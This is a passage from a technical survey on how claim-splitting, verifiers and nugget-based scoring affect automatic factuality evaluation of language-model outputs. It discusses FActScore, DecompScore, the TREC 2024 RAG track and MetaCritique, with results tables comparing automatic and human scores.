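Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system, reporting the difference with an interval, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. Measuring J separately requires some of the labels that a shared correction was supposed to save. It also doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied and J didn't differ significantly, the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind.

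### Why labels on extracted claims can't reveal dropped ones

These corrections fix only checking errors. In the worked example, the Rogan–Gladen correction changes the reported precision from 0.73 to 0.67 and recall from 0.67 to 0.71. Those values are correct for the faulty lists, but F1 is still 0.69 when it should be 0.55.

More labels on the extracted claims would not help, because they don't cover the dropped ones. Annotators who compare each claim with the critique can at least find the invented one, but removing it raises the list's precision to 6/8, or 0.75, which is even further from the true value.

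Estimating the loss requires a separate search of the original texts, and the result depends heavily on how people search. *One note in three* (2026) audited medical consultation notes written by three AI systems. Its review panel confirmed 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Omissions made up 23.1% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. The paper attributes this low share to its review procedure rather than to better notes. Fox and colleagues, who used the same notes, report that the share of notes with something worth reporting ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on the reviewers' instructions.

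Applying prediction-powered inference to whole texts can correct for errors at every stage at once. People would split, check and match a random sample of critiques, and the team would subtract the average difference between the automatic and human scores from the automatic average for all the critiques. If the automatic F1 averages 0.70 on the sample and the human F1 averages 0.55, the team subtracts 0.15. This takes far more work than labelling single claims, and it works only if people split the texts independently of the model. The annotators in Min and colleagues' study revised a list of facts that InstructGPT had drafted, which saves time but makes it easier to overlook whatever the model left out.

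## Experiments that change one stage and hold the others fixed

Inspecting a faulty claim doesn't show how much it changed the score, or whether the verifier would have judged a better claim differently. A controlled swap can show both. If two decomposers split the same biographies, and the same verifier checks both lists of claims against the same source, any consistent difference between the scores comes from the decomposers. Researchers can swap the evidence, the subclaim labels or the verifier in the same way (a study of peer reviews, covered later, swaps verifiers). In a small experiment of this kind, Kartáč and colleagues replaced 11 faulty splits with corrected ones, and the average score barely changed.

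Swapping one version of a stage for another shows how much the stage matters, but not which version is right. The comparison also needs a baseline for chance variation. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that two scoring runs on the same responses produced identical claim lists less than half the time. On a few dozen texts, the difference between two decomposers could be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same decomposer.

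### Six ways to split the same biographies

Wanner and colleagues ran six decomposers on the biographies released with FActScore, in which 12 language models each described 500 people. They checked the resulting claims with the LLaMA verifier from the FActScore study, using Wikipedia as the source.

Four of the decomposers are GPT-3.5 prompts with worked examples. They are the original FActScore prompt, one from a dataset of Wikipedia claims called WiCE, one by Sihao Chen and others with an instruction to split as much as possible, and a new one. For the new prompt, the researchers split the examples by hand, following Bertrand Russell's idea of an atomic fact, which is a property of one thing or a relation between things. The fifth decomposer also gives the model a grammatical parse of the sentence. The sixth, PredPatt, uses fixed rules to cut the parse into pieces, and a model only turns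 the pieces into sentences.

| Decomposer | Claims per biography | Share the sentence supports | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell-style prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 42.3 | 33.0 |
| Chen prompt | 32.9 | 97.2% | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 31.7 | 35.3 |
| Prompt with parse | 28.1 | 93.9% | 27.1 | 33.8 |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 29.2 | 24.1 |

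The five prompted methods gave average FActScores within 2.3 points of each other, although one of them extracted more than twice as many claims as another. PredPatt scored about 9 to 11 points lower. Scores for individual systems varied more. GPT-4's biographies scored between 51.1 and 56.1 depending on the prompt, and this five-point range is larger than GPT-4's 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT under the FActScore prompt.

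PredPatt produced some nonsense, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". It also turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", which the original sentence arguably supports but Wikipedia is unlikely to state. The effects of these two faults can be compared using a second set of scores, which Wanner and colleagues computed after discarding every subclaim that a model judged unsupported by the original sentence. PredPatt's gap to the FActScore prompt narrowed only from 11.2 points to 10.4, so most of the gap came from subclaims that the model had judged faithful.

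The WiCE prompt probably scores low because FActScore penalizes short lists of claims, and this prompt produces the shortest ones. On Alpaca 13B's brief biographies, where it produced about 11 claims each, it scored 5.7 points below the FActScore prompt. On ChatGPT's biographies, where it produced about 20 each, the gap was 0.8 points. Swapping the decomposer correctly identifies it as the source of the difference, but the difference doesn't reflect precision.

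### Does DecompScore reward redundancy?

To choose among the decomposers, Wanner and colleagues proposed DecompScore, which is the average number of subclaims per text that the original sentences support:

$$\text{DecompScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{s \in S_i} \mathbb{1}[\,s \text{ is supported by the sentence it came from}\,]$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts and $S_i$ is the list of subclaims from text $i$. The same LLaMA model decides whether a sentence supports a subclaim. A higher score is supposed to mean finer splitting and better coverage.

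DecompScore counts supported claims, so a decomposer loses nothing by adding unsupported ones. PredPatt added four unsupported claims per biography and still scored higher than the WiCE prompt, which added 0.2. Redundant claims also raise the score. A decomposer could turn the first claim of the tea critique into "The study followed students", "The study followed 40 students" and "The study followed only 40 students". All three are supported, so DecompScore rises from 1 to 3 with no new information.

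Wanner and colleagues also read every method's output for two sentences written by GPT-4, about Alfred Hitchcock and John Nash. The FActScore and Chen prompts produced many overlapping claims about Nash, each repeating an earlier one with a detail added. The Russell-style prompt separated more distinct pieces of information, and it was the only method to split "suspenseful" from "thrilling". This supports their view that its high score reflects finer claims rather than repetition, but two sentences are weak evidence about 6,000 biographies. They also report a correlation of 0.998 between DecompScore and a count by a separate entailment model. Both counts rise with the length of the list of claims, so the correlation would be high even if the two models often disagreed about individual claims.

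Redundancy also distorts precision. *Core* (2024) describes how a writer can raise factual precision without being more accurate, either by adding trivially true statements or by repeating whatever is most likely to be right. It proposes counting only subclaims that are unique and informative. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, filtering claims for relevance lowered precision for the methods that produce long answers, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a second test set.

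### Changing the evidence and the subclaim labels

The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of splitting prompt. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* rechecked biography claims against each person's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that gave long answers, and their ranking changed.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, by Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, varies both the evidence and the labels on the subclaims. The study uses 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, paired with news articles from within two days of the event. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 subclaims, which the researchers checked by hand. Three doctoral students labelled each subclaim true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified the label. Akhter and colleagues then asked Qwen3-14B,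 an open reasoning model, whether each whole rumour was true or false, leaving out unverified rumours.

Qwen received either all the evidence, repeated after every subclaim, or only the sentences marked for that subclaim. The subclaims came with human labels, no labels, or labels predicted by either Qwen itself or a graph neural network, a smaller model trained on this data.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
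|---|---|---|
| Whole rumour, all evidence | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Subclaims, repeated evidence, no labels | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Subclaims, repeated evidence, human labels | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Subclaims, own evidence, no labels | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Subclaims, own evidence, human labels | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Subclaims, own evidence, Qwen's labels | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| Subclaims, own evidence, network's labels | 0.584 | 0.596 |
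| Subclaims, repeated evidence, Qwen's labels | 0.434 | 0.441 |
| Subclaims, repeated evidence, network's labels | 0.442 | 0.440 |

Splitting clearly helped only when each subclaim had its own evidence and a human label. With repeated evidence and human labels, the gain over checking the whole rumour was too small to distinguish from chance. With repeated evidence and predicted labels, splitting made results much worse. On two other datasets, which had neither human labels nor matched evidence, splitting made no significant difference for claims about COVID-19 (macro-F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725) but hurt performance on MMM-Fact, a mixed collection (from 0.755 to 0.688).

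The gain in the best condition is about five or six points, partly because people selected the evidence, which doesn't happen in an automatic pipeline. The annotators chose the smallest set of sentences that justified their label, so the evidence already reflects their judgment of what matters.

The harm from predicted labels is less certain than the table suggests. The published label shares are consistent with a test split of 78 rumours, of which 55 are labelled true or false and only 16 are false. Misclassifying one false rumour therefore lowers balanced accuracy by about three points, and the results for the network's labels varied widely between runs. The prompts also differed, as only the one for whole rumours included an instruction not to demand perfect evidence. Akhter and colleagues conclude that a cautious labeller, which often answers "unverified", does less damage than a bold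 one. The network was more cautious than Qwen (35% unverified against 16%), but the final scores are too close and too noisy to show an advantage.

Whether splitting hurts performance also depends on the measure when subclaims have their own evidence and no labels. Macro-F1 is lower than for the whole rumour, but balanced accuracy is higher.

### Easier checks and more chances to go wrong

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, offer a general account of these mixed results. They combined three decomposers with three verifiers on four datasets and compared each combination with checking the text whole. For single claims from Wikipedia (WiCE) and for longer ChatGPT answers (a dataset called FELM), the balanced accuracies were:

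| Text and verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore | WiCE prompt | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Single claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| Answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

AlignScore, the weakest verifier, gained a little from two of the three decomposers. MiniCheck lost 3 to 9 points on single claims but gained slightly on longer answers with two of the decomposers. GPT-4o-mini lost up to 7 points on those longer answers, though it gained 2 with VeriScore.

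Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade. A verifier is more accurate on a simple subclaim than on a complex text, but every split adds faults of its own and every subclaim needs its own search for evidence. They write the gain from splitting as

$$\Delta = A(k_d)(1-E) - A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

where $A(k)$ is the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, $k_o$ and $k_d$ are the complexities before and after splitting, $e_r$ is the chance that one search misleads the verifier, and $E$ is the combined chance of a splitting or search error. Suppose that $e_r$ is 0.05 and $E$ is 0.15. A weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80 on simpler claims goes from 0.57 to 0.68 overall. A strong one that rises from 0.85 to 0.90 goes from 0.81 to 0.77, so splitting hurts it.

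The formula is a useful way to think about the problem, but it is hard to test because Hu and colleagues never measured $E$ or $e_r$, and almost any result fits some value of $E$. The formula also assumes that every error produces a wrong verdict, but errors can cancel out or have no effect.

Directly varying a text's length and how finely it is split is a better test. Hu and colleagues joined one to nine single-sentence claims from Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a set number of subclaims. For one-sentence texts, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine subclaims. For six-sentence texts, it rose from 0.68 unsplit to 0.79 with two subclaims, then fell back to 0.68 with nine. A second experiment is less convincing because it lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the preceding sentences but kept the original labels, although the added sentences may not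 have the same support. The unsplit score fell from 80.0 to 55.5, and splitting the longer claims raised it by at most one point.

Some of the "noise" comes from how the verdicts are combined. Hu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the subclaims' support scores and accept the text if it is above 0.5. With three subclaims at 0.95 and one at 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.73 but the harmonic mean is 0.17. A text with one subclaim at 0.05 would need 20 others at 0.95 to be accepted. This method is close to scoring by the weakest claim and is prone to the same false alarms.

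Each subclaim also triggers a new search, so changing the decomposer changes the evidence, and these swaps can't separate the two effects. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced that verifier, held the document fixed and accepted a claim only if all its parts passed. Splitting claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's results and had mixed effects on specialized verifiers, at two to four times the cost.

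### Which splitting errors mattered

Hu and colleagues also read cases in which the verifier was right about the whole text and wrong after the split. They sorted the faults into four types:

- Omission of context, including lost links such as cause or contrast.
- Ambiguity, such as "this event" or a bare surname.
- Over-decomposition, meaning repeated claims or needless fragments.
- Alteration of the original meaning.

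GPT-4o then labelled the faults in the full datasets. The FActScore prompt produced more over-decomposition, while VeriScore produced more omissions. In one example about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter, VeriScore dropped the closing sentence about what the aircraft's success depends on. Because the rates come from GPT-4o's labels and models are poor at detecting omissions, VeriScore's omission rate may be too low.

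Repairing these faults gives stronger evidence that they matter. When a model checked each split for the four types of fault and revised it, balanced accuracy on the longer answers with the FActScore prompt and GPT-4o-mini rose from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above the 65.3 reached without splitting. Accuracy with VeriScore's splits, which was higher to begin with, rose by only a point. On political claims, neither method gained more than about half a point.

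### A rigid scheme compared with ordinary splitting

If a particular way of splitting causes the harm, another way should avoid it. *The Warrant Gap*, by Dey and Collomosse, compares two. The rigid scheme asks separately who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks for evidence on each slot that the claim uses. The ordinary scheme splits a claim into however many atomic claims it seems to contain. FEVER and SciFact supply one passage of evidence per claim, and 5PILS and DP supply several retrieved documents. Accuracy was:

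| Model and scheme | 5PILS | DP | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unsplit | 71.8 | 57.9 | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, rigid slots | 71.1 | 41.5 | 64.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, atomic claims | 66.5 | 57.4 | 87.2 | 72.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, unsplit | 74.8 | 61.9 | 88.7 | 76.1 |
| Gemma2-9B, rigid slots | 66.2 | 66.3 | 61.1 | 68.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, atomic claims | 76.5 | 64.2 | 93.3 | 73.9 |

The rigid slots lowered Gemma's score on FEVER by 27.6 points, while atomic claims raised it by 4.6. Across all eight comparisons, the average score fell by about 10 points with the rigid slots and barely changed with atomic claims. Dey and Collomosse conclude that the slots caused the drop, not splitting itself.

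The largest differences are weaker evidence for this than they look. FEVER claims are short, and Dey and Collomosse note that atomic splitting leaves them close to a single fact, so the FEVER column mostly compares rigid splitting with very little splitting. The 5PILS claims are a fairer test because they break into about three parts. On these claims, atomic splitting raised Gemma's score by 1.7 points but lowered Qwen's by 5.3, a worse result than with the slots.

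They also kept the slots but then rechecked the evidence against the full claim, which recovered 53% of the lost accuracy. The recovery fits the explanation that slots lose context, though the recheck also brings back a form of the unsplit judgment.

### When the wrong claim is the important one

The opposite design keeps the whole scoring procedure fixed and changes the text. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o write a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 questions. GPT-4o then made two altered copies of every answer, one that left out the most important information and one that got it wrong. For example, it changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in an answer about Geronimo's tribe.

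For questions with a single answer, the average scores were:

| Score | Unaltered | Key claim missing | Key claim wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (precision) | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision on vital claims only | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall of reference points | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Recall of vital reference points only | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |

An answer that gets the question wrong loses only six points of ordinary precision. The answers had about 22 subclaims, so each false subclaim lowers precision by 4.5 points, and six points equals about one and a third false subclaims. The pattern was the same for open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography, where wrong information lowered precision by five points and missing information did not lower it.

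The omission result is even more striking because the edits were large. Removing the key information cut the average list by about a quarter, from 22.4 subclaims to 16.9, but precision didn't fall because the remaining claims were just as accurate.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues propose a set of scores called VITAL. A model ranks the subclaims by how much they matter to the question and labels the top ones vital. Precision on vital claims alone falls by 24 points when the key claim is wrong. It does not fall when the key claim is missing, because the model labels the top remaining claims vital instead (3.6 per answer, compared with 4.3 before). Only recall against a separate list detects the omission.

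VITAL also flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported. It flagged 90% of the single-answer texts with a wrong key claim, but also 45% of the unaltered ones. Some of those unaltered answers may have contained real errors, but a user would have to recheck nearly half of all ordinary answers. For open-ended questions, where "vital" is harder to define, it flagged 74% of the texts with a wrong key claim and 53% of the unaltered ones.

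GPT-4o wrote the answers, altered them, split them into claims, ranked the claims and checked them. The altered copies also aren't always clearly wrong. One sentence in the Geronimo copy includes "Sioux" but still places him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache. The drops could be larger or smaller with other models or human editors, but ordinary precision would still be insensitive because it gives every claim equal weight.

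### Why a right verdict doesn't prove a faithful split

The studies agree that splitting claims doesn't improve verdicts by itself. It tends to help when the text is long, the verifier is weak and each part has its own evidence. For short claims and capable verifiers, it usually makes little difference or makes verdicts worse. Results on numerical claims fit this pattern. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting raised macro-F1 by 31.6%, while *Think Right, Not More* (2025), which has a model reason through many attempts, found that sub-questions made verdicts worse by drawing the reasoning towards side issues. Verifiers have improved much since most of these experiments, so accuracy is probably now a weaker reason to split claims than giving partial credit or locating errors.

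Even when splitting raises verdict accuracy, the subclaims may not be faithful to the original claim. One rumour that Akhter and colleagues used was that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France. The plane carried 150, so the annotators marked the subclaim about the number false, but the rumour as a whole is labelled "true" because the crash was real. A decomposer that dropped the number would remove the one error and leave only true subclaims, making a correct verdict on the rumour more likely.

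The same can happen with false texts. If a text has two errors and the decomposer drops one, the other is enough for the right verdict. Dropped claims affect verdict accuracy only when they change the final answer, and the decomposer can drop many claims from a long text without changing its yes-or-no verdict.

Splitting a text can also lose what it asserted, even when every resulting claim passes the check. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography that mixes two people called Dick Hanley, a football figure and a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each atomic fact for one man or the other, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%, although no such person exists.

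A verifier can also reach the right verdict without good grounds. On DP, Llama 3.1 8B judged 67.4% of whole claims correctly, but according to an entailment model, the cited passage implied the claim for only 29.7% of its "supports" verdicts. The entailment model is strict, confirming only 58.5% of the justified verdicts and 8.2% of the unjustified ones on datasets with human-marked evidence. The Rogan–Gladen correction for these rates raises 29.7% to about 43%, a rough figure because the rates come from other datasets. Even so, more than half of Llama's "supports" verdicts would lack a passage that implies the claim.

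This matters most for decomposers tuned to improve a verifier's results. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) adapts how finely a text is split to what the verifier handles best. That is a sensible way to get better verdicts, but the verifier may do best on claims that are vaguer or easier than what the text asserted. Magomere and colleagues trained a decomposer and had people inspect its claims, and found that search and verification limited the final results. Even a faithful split may therefore improve accuracy only a little.

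There is also no agreed standard that could replace inspecting the claims. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works related to formal methods in fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to write a claim in checkable form. Until such a standard exists, the practical course is to combine the two designs by swapping decomposers and then reading the claims behind a sample of verdicts that changed and a sample that stayed right. The second sample is needed because a dropped error would otherwise go unnoticed there.

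## Whether automatic scores rank systems as human scores do

Someone choosing between systems needs the better system to get the higher score, even if some individual verdicts are wrong. To test whether automatic scores do this, researchers score the same systems both automatically and with human judges, then compare the rankings.

The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of systems. Suppose that people rank four systems A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the automatic score ranks them A, C, B, D. Four systems make six pairs. The rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one (B and C), so

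$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order is $(1-\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.9 means that one pair in 20 is in the wrong order. Every pair counts equally, whether it involves the two best systems or the two worst.

### The TREC 2024 experiment

The most thorough test of this kind comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups run their systems on a shared task and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplies human assessors. One 2024 task was retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of web passages and writes an answer of up to 400 words from what it finds. The queries came from Bing's search logs and included "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade".

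The score is a form of claim recall. TREC calls the reference points "nuggets", and a nugget is "vital" if no answer can be good without it. An answer's main score is the share of vital nuggets it fully contains.

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, compared human and automatic versions of both steps, writing the nuggets and matching them to answers. For 20 queries, assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch, which took about 2.5 hours per query. For another 36, they spent about an hour per query editing a draft by GPT-4o. The same assessor then read the answers and marked which nuggets each one contained, without seeing any model's judgment. In the fully automatic version, a model chose the relevant passages, and GPT-4o wrote the nuggets and did the matching. The comparison covered 45 submitted systems:

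| Human scores that the automatic scores were compared with | Queries | Tau, vital nuggets | Tau, all nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited nuggets, human matching | 36 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| The same, with fewer queries | 20 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
| Human-written nuggets, human matching | 20 | 0.727 | 0.758 |

Forty-five systems make 990 pairs. A tau of 0.887 means that about 56 of those pairs are in the wrong order, and a tau of 0.727 means that about 135 are. Pradeep and colleagues consider 0.887 high enough to validate a metric by their field's standards. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) suggests a minimum of 0.9 for replacing human labels, and both values fall below it.

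### How much the model's draft shaped the edited nuggets

Having fewer queries explains part of the drop from 0.887 to 0.727, as the middle row shows. The remaining 0.1 could be due to chance or to the different queries. Pradeep and colleagues suggest it could also arise because a draft anchors the assessors who edit it, so their nuggets resemble the model's.

If GPT-4o overlooks an important fact, an assessor who edits its nuggets could easily overlook it too, and the automatic and human scores would then agree for the wrong reason. An example in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) supports this. It shows the nuggets for a query about African rulers before and after editing. The assessor made substantial changes, such as splitting "sold war captives, criminals, and debtors" into three nuggets. The model had marked 11 nuggets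 as vital, while the assessor marked only six, including three that the model had not. But 17 of the 18 edited nuggets correspond to something in the model's list. The exception, about raids to capture slaves, may have come from the longer draft that the assessor saw.

The human-written nuggets are therefore the better test, and they produced the lowest correlation. The next edition of the track had no condition with human-written nuggets. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of scoring answers, and even the most manual one starts from nuggets that models wrote.

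### Rankings for a single query

Agreement was much weaker when Pradeep and colleagues ranked the systems separately for each query. The average tau per query was between 0.360 and 0.539, depending on the nuggets and the score, so roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs of systems were in the wrong order. When they pooled every answer to every query into one ranking, tau was between 0.297 and 0.438. A pooled ranking also compares answers to different queries, so agreement falls if the automatic nuggets are too demanding for one query and too easy for another.

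Pradeep and colleagues then automated only the matching and kept the edited nuggets. For vital nuggets, the average tau per query rose from 0.490 to 0.662, and the pooled tau from 0.328 to 0.599. Human-written nuggets showed the same pattern. Much of the disagreement on single queries therefore came from the nuggets or from the passages they were drawn from, since the fully automatic version also let a model decide which passages were relevant. A team with limited human time would do better to spend it on the reference lists and leave the matching to a model.

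It isn't clear how close to 1 the per-query figure could get. Only one assessor matched the nuggets for each query, so nobody knows how well two assessors would have agreed.

### Was the model stricter than the assessors?

Assessors and GPT-4o could mark each nugget as fully supported by the answer, partly supported or not supported. On the edited nuggets, their judgments were:

| | Assessors | GPT-4o |
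|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 35.6% | 27.2% |
| Partly supported | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Not supported | 57.9% | 54.1% |

Pradeep and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was somewhat stricter than the human assessors. This is true under their main score because it gives no credit for partial support, but GPT-4o also marked fewer nuggets as unsupported. With half credit for partial support, the assessors' judgments average about 39% and GPT-4o's about 37%, so most of the difference comes from the threshold between partial and full support. A different prompt might change GPT-4o's threshold.

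GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on full support for 23.8% of the nuggets. GPT-4o gave full credit to about two thirds of the nuggets that the assessors fully credited, and to about 5% of the others. But it was sometimes more generous than the assessor. One answer said that African rulers transported captives to the coast, where Europeans bought them. GPT-4o accepted this as covering the nugget "African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts", but the assessor did not, presumably because the answer never mentions forts. The answer was credited with 4 of 9 vital nuggets in the automatic version of the evaluation and 1 of 6 in the human version.

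### Why the ranking can be right when many verdicts are wrong

A matcher with the same error rates on every system shrinks the gaps between the systems' scores but keeps their order, as a verifier does with precision scores. At roughly GPT-4o's error rates here, two systems that actually cover 60% and 40% of the vital nuggets would score about 42% and 30%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 12.

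On a single query, chance can easily reverse that order. The edited lists have about nine vital nuggets each, so one wrong verdict changes an answer's score by about 11 points, nearly the whole gap. The 36 queries together have about 300 vital nuggets, so the random errors largely average out.

The systems also differed greatly in quality. In the initial results, human scores ranged from 0.67 for the best system to below 0.15 near the bottom, and even a crude score ranks most pairs correctly when the differences are that large. The 2024 paper *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* reanalyses a different part of the same TREC track, in which a model called UMBRELA judged whether the passages that 75 systems had found were relevant. Tau was 0.89 for all the systems and 0.84 without the 15 worst, so including very bad systems can raise tau even when the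 judge is no better.

### Close averages and wrong levels

A high tau does not show whether a score of 0.42 means that an answer covers 42% of what it should. The system that people ranked first in the initial TREC results had a human score of 0.67 and an automatic score of 0.42. By contrast, *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* notes that models often grade documents as more relevant than people do, even in studies where tau is above 0.85.

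*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared average automatic scores directly with the average human score. Its pipeline extracts claims from long stretches of text at once and skips the web search for claims that the model is confident about. Ten annotators corrected the pipeline's claims and verdicts for 400 answers by four models. The score combines precision with a penalty when the number of supported claims differs from the number of claims that the annotators found in the answer. FaStfact averaged 0.780 and the human average was 0.792, while four older pipelines averaged between 0.899 and 0.987.

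That close average hides larger errors in opposite directions:

| Source of the questions | Human score | FaStfact |
|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 0.901 | 0.858 |
| HelloBench | 0.889 | 0.774 |
| LongFact | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 0.802 | 0.776 |
| FActScore biographies | 0.522 | 0.677 |

The typical error is about seven points rather than one. FaStfact overstated the weakest set and understated the other four, narrowing the range of scores from 38 points to 18. The comparison with other pipelines also favours FaStfact, because the annotators started from its output and left about 15 of its 17 claims per answer unchanged.

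Two verifiers with similar accuracy can also misjudge a system's error rate in opposite directions. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five verifiers on 14 datasets of claims that people had checked against documents. On one set of summaries, all five had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate of every system that had written summaries, by up to 12.9 points, while two small MiniCheck models overestimated error rates. The gaps grew when a summary counted as correct only if every claim passed, and GPT-4 Turbo then underestimated one system's error rate by 29.8 points. The direction also changed between datasets, so a user can't apply the same correction to all of them.

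### Choosing between close systems

People often use these scores to choose between good systems, where the differences are small. In the initial TREC results, the system that people ranked first came only ninth in the automatic ranking, although the overall tau between the two rankings looks respectable at 0.783. Its automatic score was 0.001 below that of a system people had ranked 14th, even though people had scored it 0.67 and the other system 0.51.

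Automatic scores can agree with human scores less about the top systems than about the ranking as a whole. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found that, for labels by GPT-4, measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking were much lower than Kendall's tau, and concluded that such labels fail to identify the best systems. The human and model labels covered different queries, which may account for some of the disagreement.

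Godbole and Jia report that GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of system pairs wrong and the best MiniCheck model 20%, averaged over eight datasets. They counted a pair as wrong if the human labels showed a statistically significant difference and the verifier's didn't, or the other way round. The errors are less serious than they sound, because no verifier ever put one system significantly ahead when people had put the other significantly ahead. The datasets had at most six systems each and few claims per system, so most of the pairs were too close for the human labels to separate. The results are mainly a reason not to treat a small difference as real, or a missing difference as proof that two systems are equal.

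Human labels can also change a ranking, so a tau below 1 isn't always due to errors in the model's labels. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of document search in Brazilian Portuguese, rankings based on model labels had a tau of 0.79 to 0.87 with the reference ranking. One human annotator's labels moved the third-ranked system to ninth. The score was the share of relevant documents among the top ten, a coarse measure on which one changed label can matter a good deal.

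### Systems outside the validated group

A tau applies to the systems that were compared, and may not hold for a new system whose errors the verifier handles differently. Godbole and Jia found that the verifiers they tested often accepted unsupported claims that reused the document's wording and rejected supported claims that paraphrased it. A new system that copies less would lose points for paraphrasing. The pair also found that on one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged the error rates of small models by 7.3 points but those of large models by only 0.8.

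The problem is worse when the system being scored also uses the judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) simulated this by using UMBRELA both to reorder the passages that each TREC system had found and to score the results. For the top 60 systems, tau with the human ranking fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top 20, it was 0.44. Repeatedly tuning a system against an automatic score may cause a milder version of the same effect.

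A change in the scoring setup can be mistaken for a difference between systems. Wan and colleagues used FaStfact to rank 13 models, and the small Qwen2.5-7B scored well above the much larger Qwen2.5-72B (0.766 against 0.612). They take this as a sign that factuality depends on more than size. But by their figures, scoring an answer cost at least 3 cents on average for each of the top seven models and at most 0.4 cents for each of the bottom six. If the two groups were scored with different versions of the pipeline, that could explain some of the gap.

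Godbole and Jia therefore advise checking the verifier by hand on claims from both systems before concluding that one makes fewer errors. They also tried using human labels for one system to correct the scores of the others. Moving the verifier's acceptance threshold until its error rate for the labelled system matched the human one reduced the average error in the other systems' scores from 3–15 points to 2–6. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity, as Rogan and Gladen did, was much less reliable. When the labels came from the most accurate system, that correction raised the average error on one dataset from 4.5 points to 65.6, because the system had made too few mistakes to estimate how often the verifier catches them.

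## Human checks on critiques scored point by point

Most of the human checks so far concern biographies, answers and summaries, which a verifier can compare with Wikipedia, search results or a source document. A critique is harder to check because a claim such as "the answer skips a step" has to be compared with both the answer and a standard for what a good answer would contain. MetaCritique, an early method for scoring critiques claim by claim, used a model to supply that standard.

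### What GPT-4 produced and what people labelled

Sun and colleagues published MetaCritique in January 2024. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but later studies still build on the design. The researchers took 100 questions with flawed model answers from Shepherd, a dataset of critiques. The questions cover reasoning, entailment, question answering and summarization. Each answer came with one critique by a person, and the researchers added two by models picked at random from eight systems, for a total of 300 critiques.

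GPT-4 wrote a reference answer to each question and a reference critique of each flawed answer, then split all 400 critiques into claims. Two postgraduate students decided whether each claim in the 300 critiques being scored was correct, and whether each of those critiques covered each claim in the corresponding reference critique. A third student reviewed their work and settled disagreements. The study computed its gold scores from these labels.

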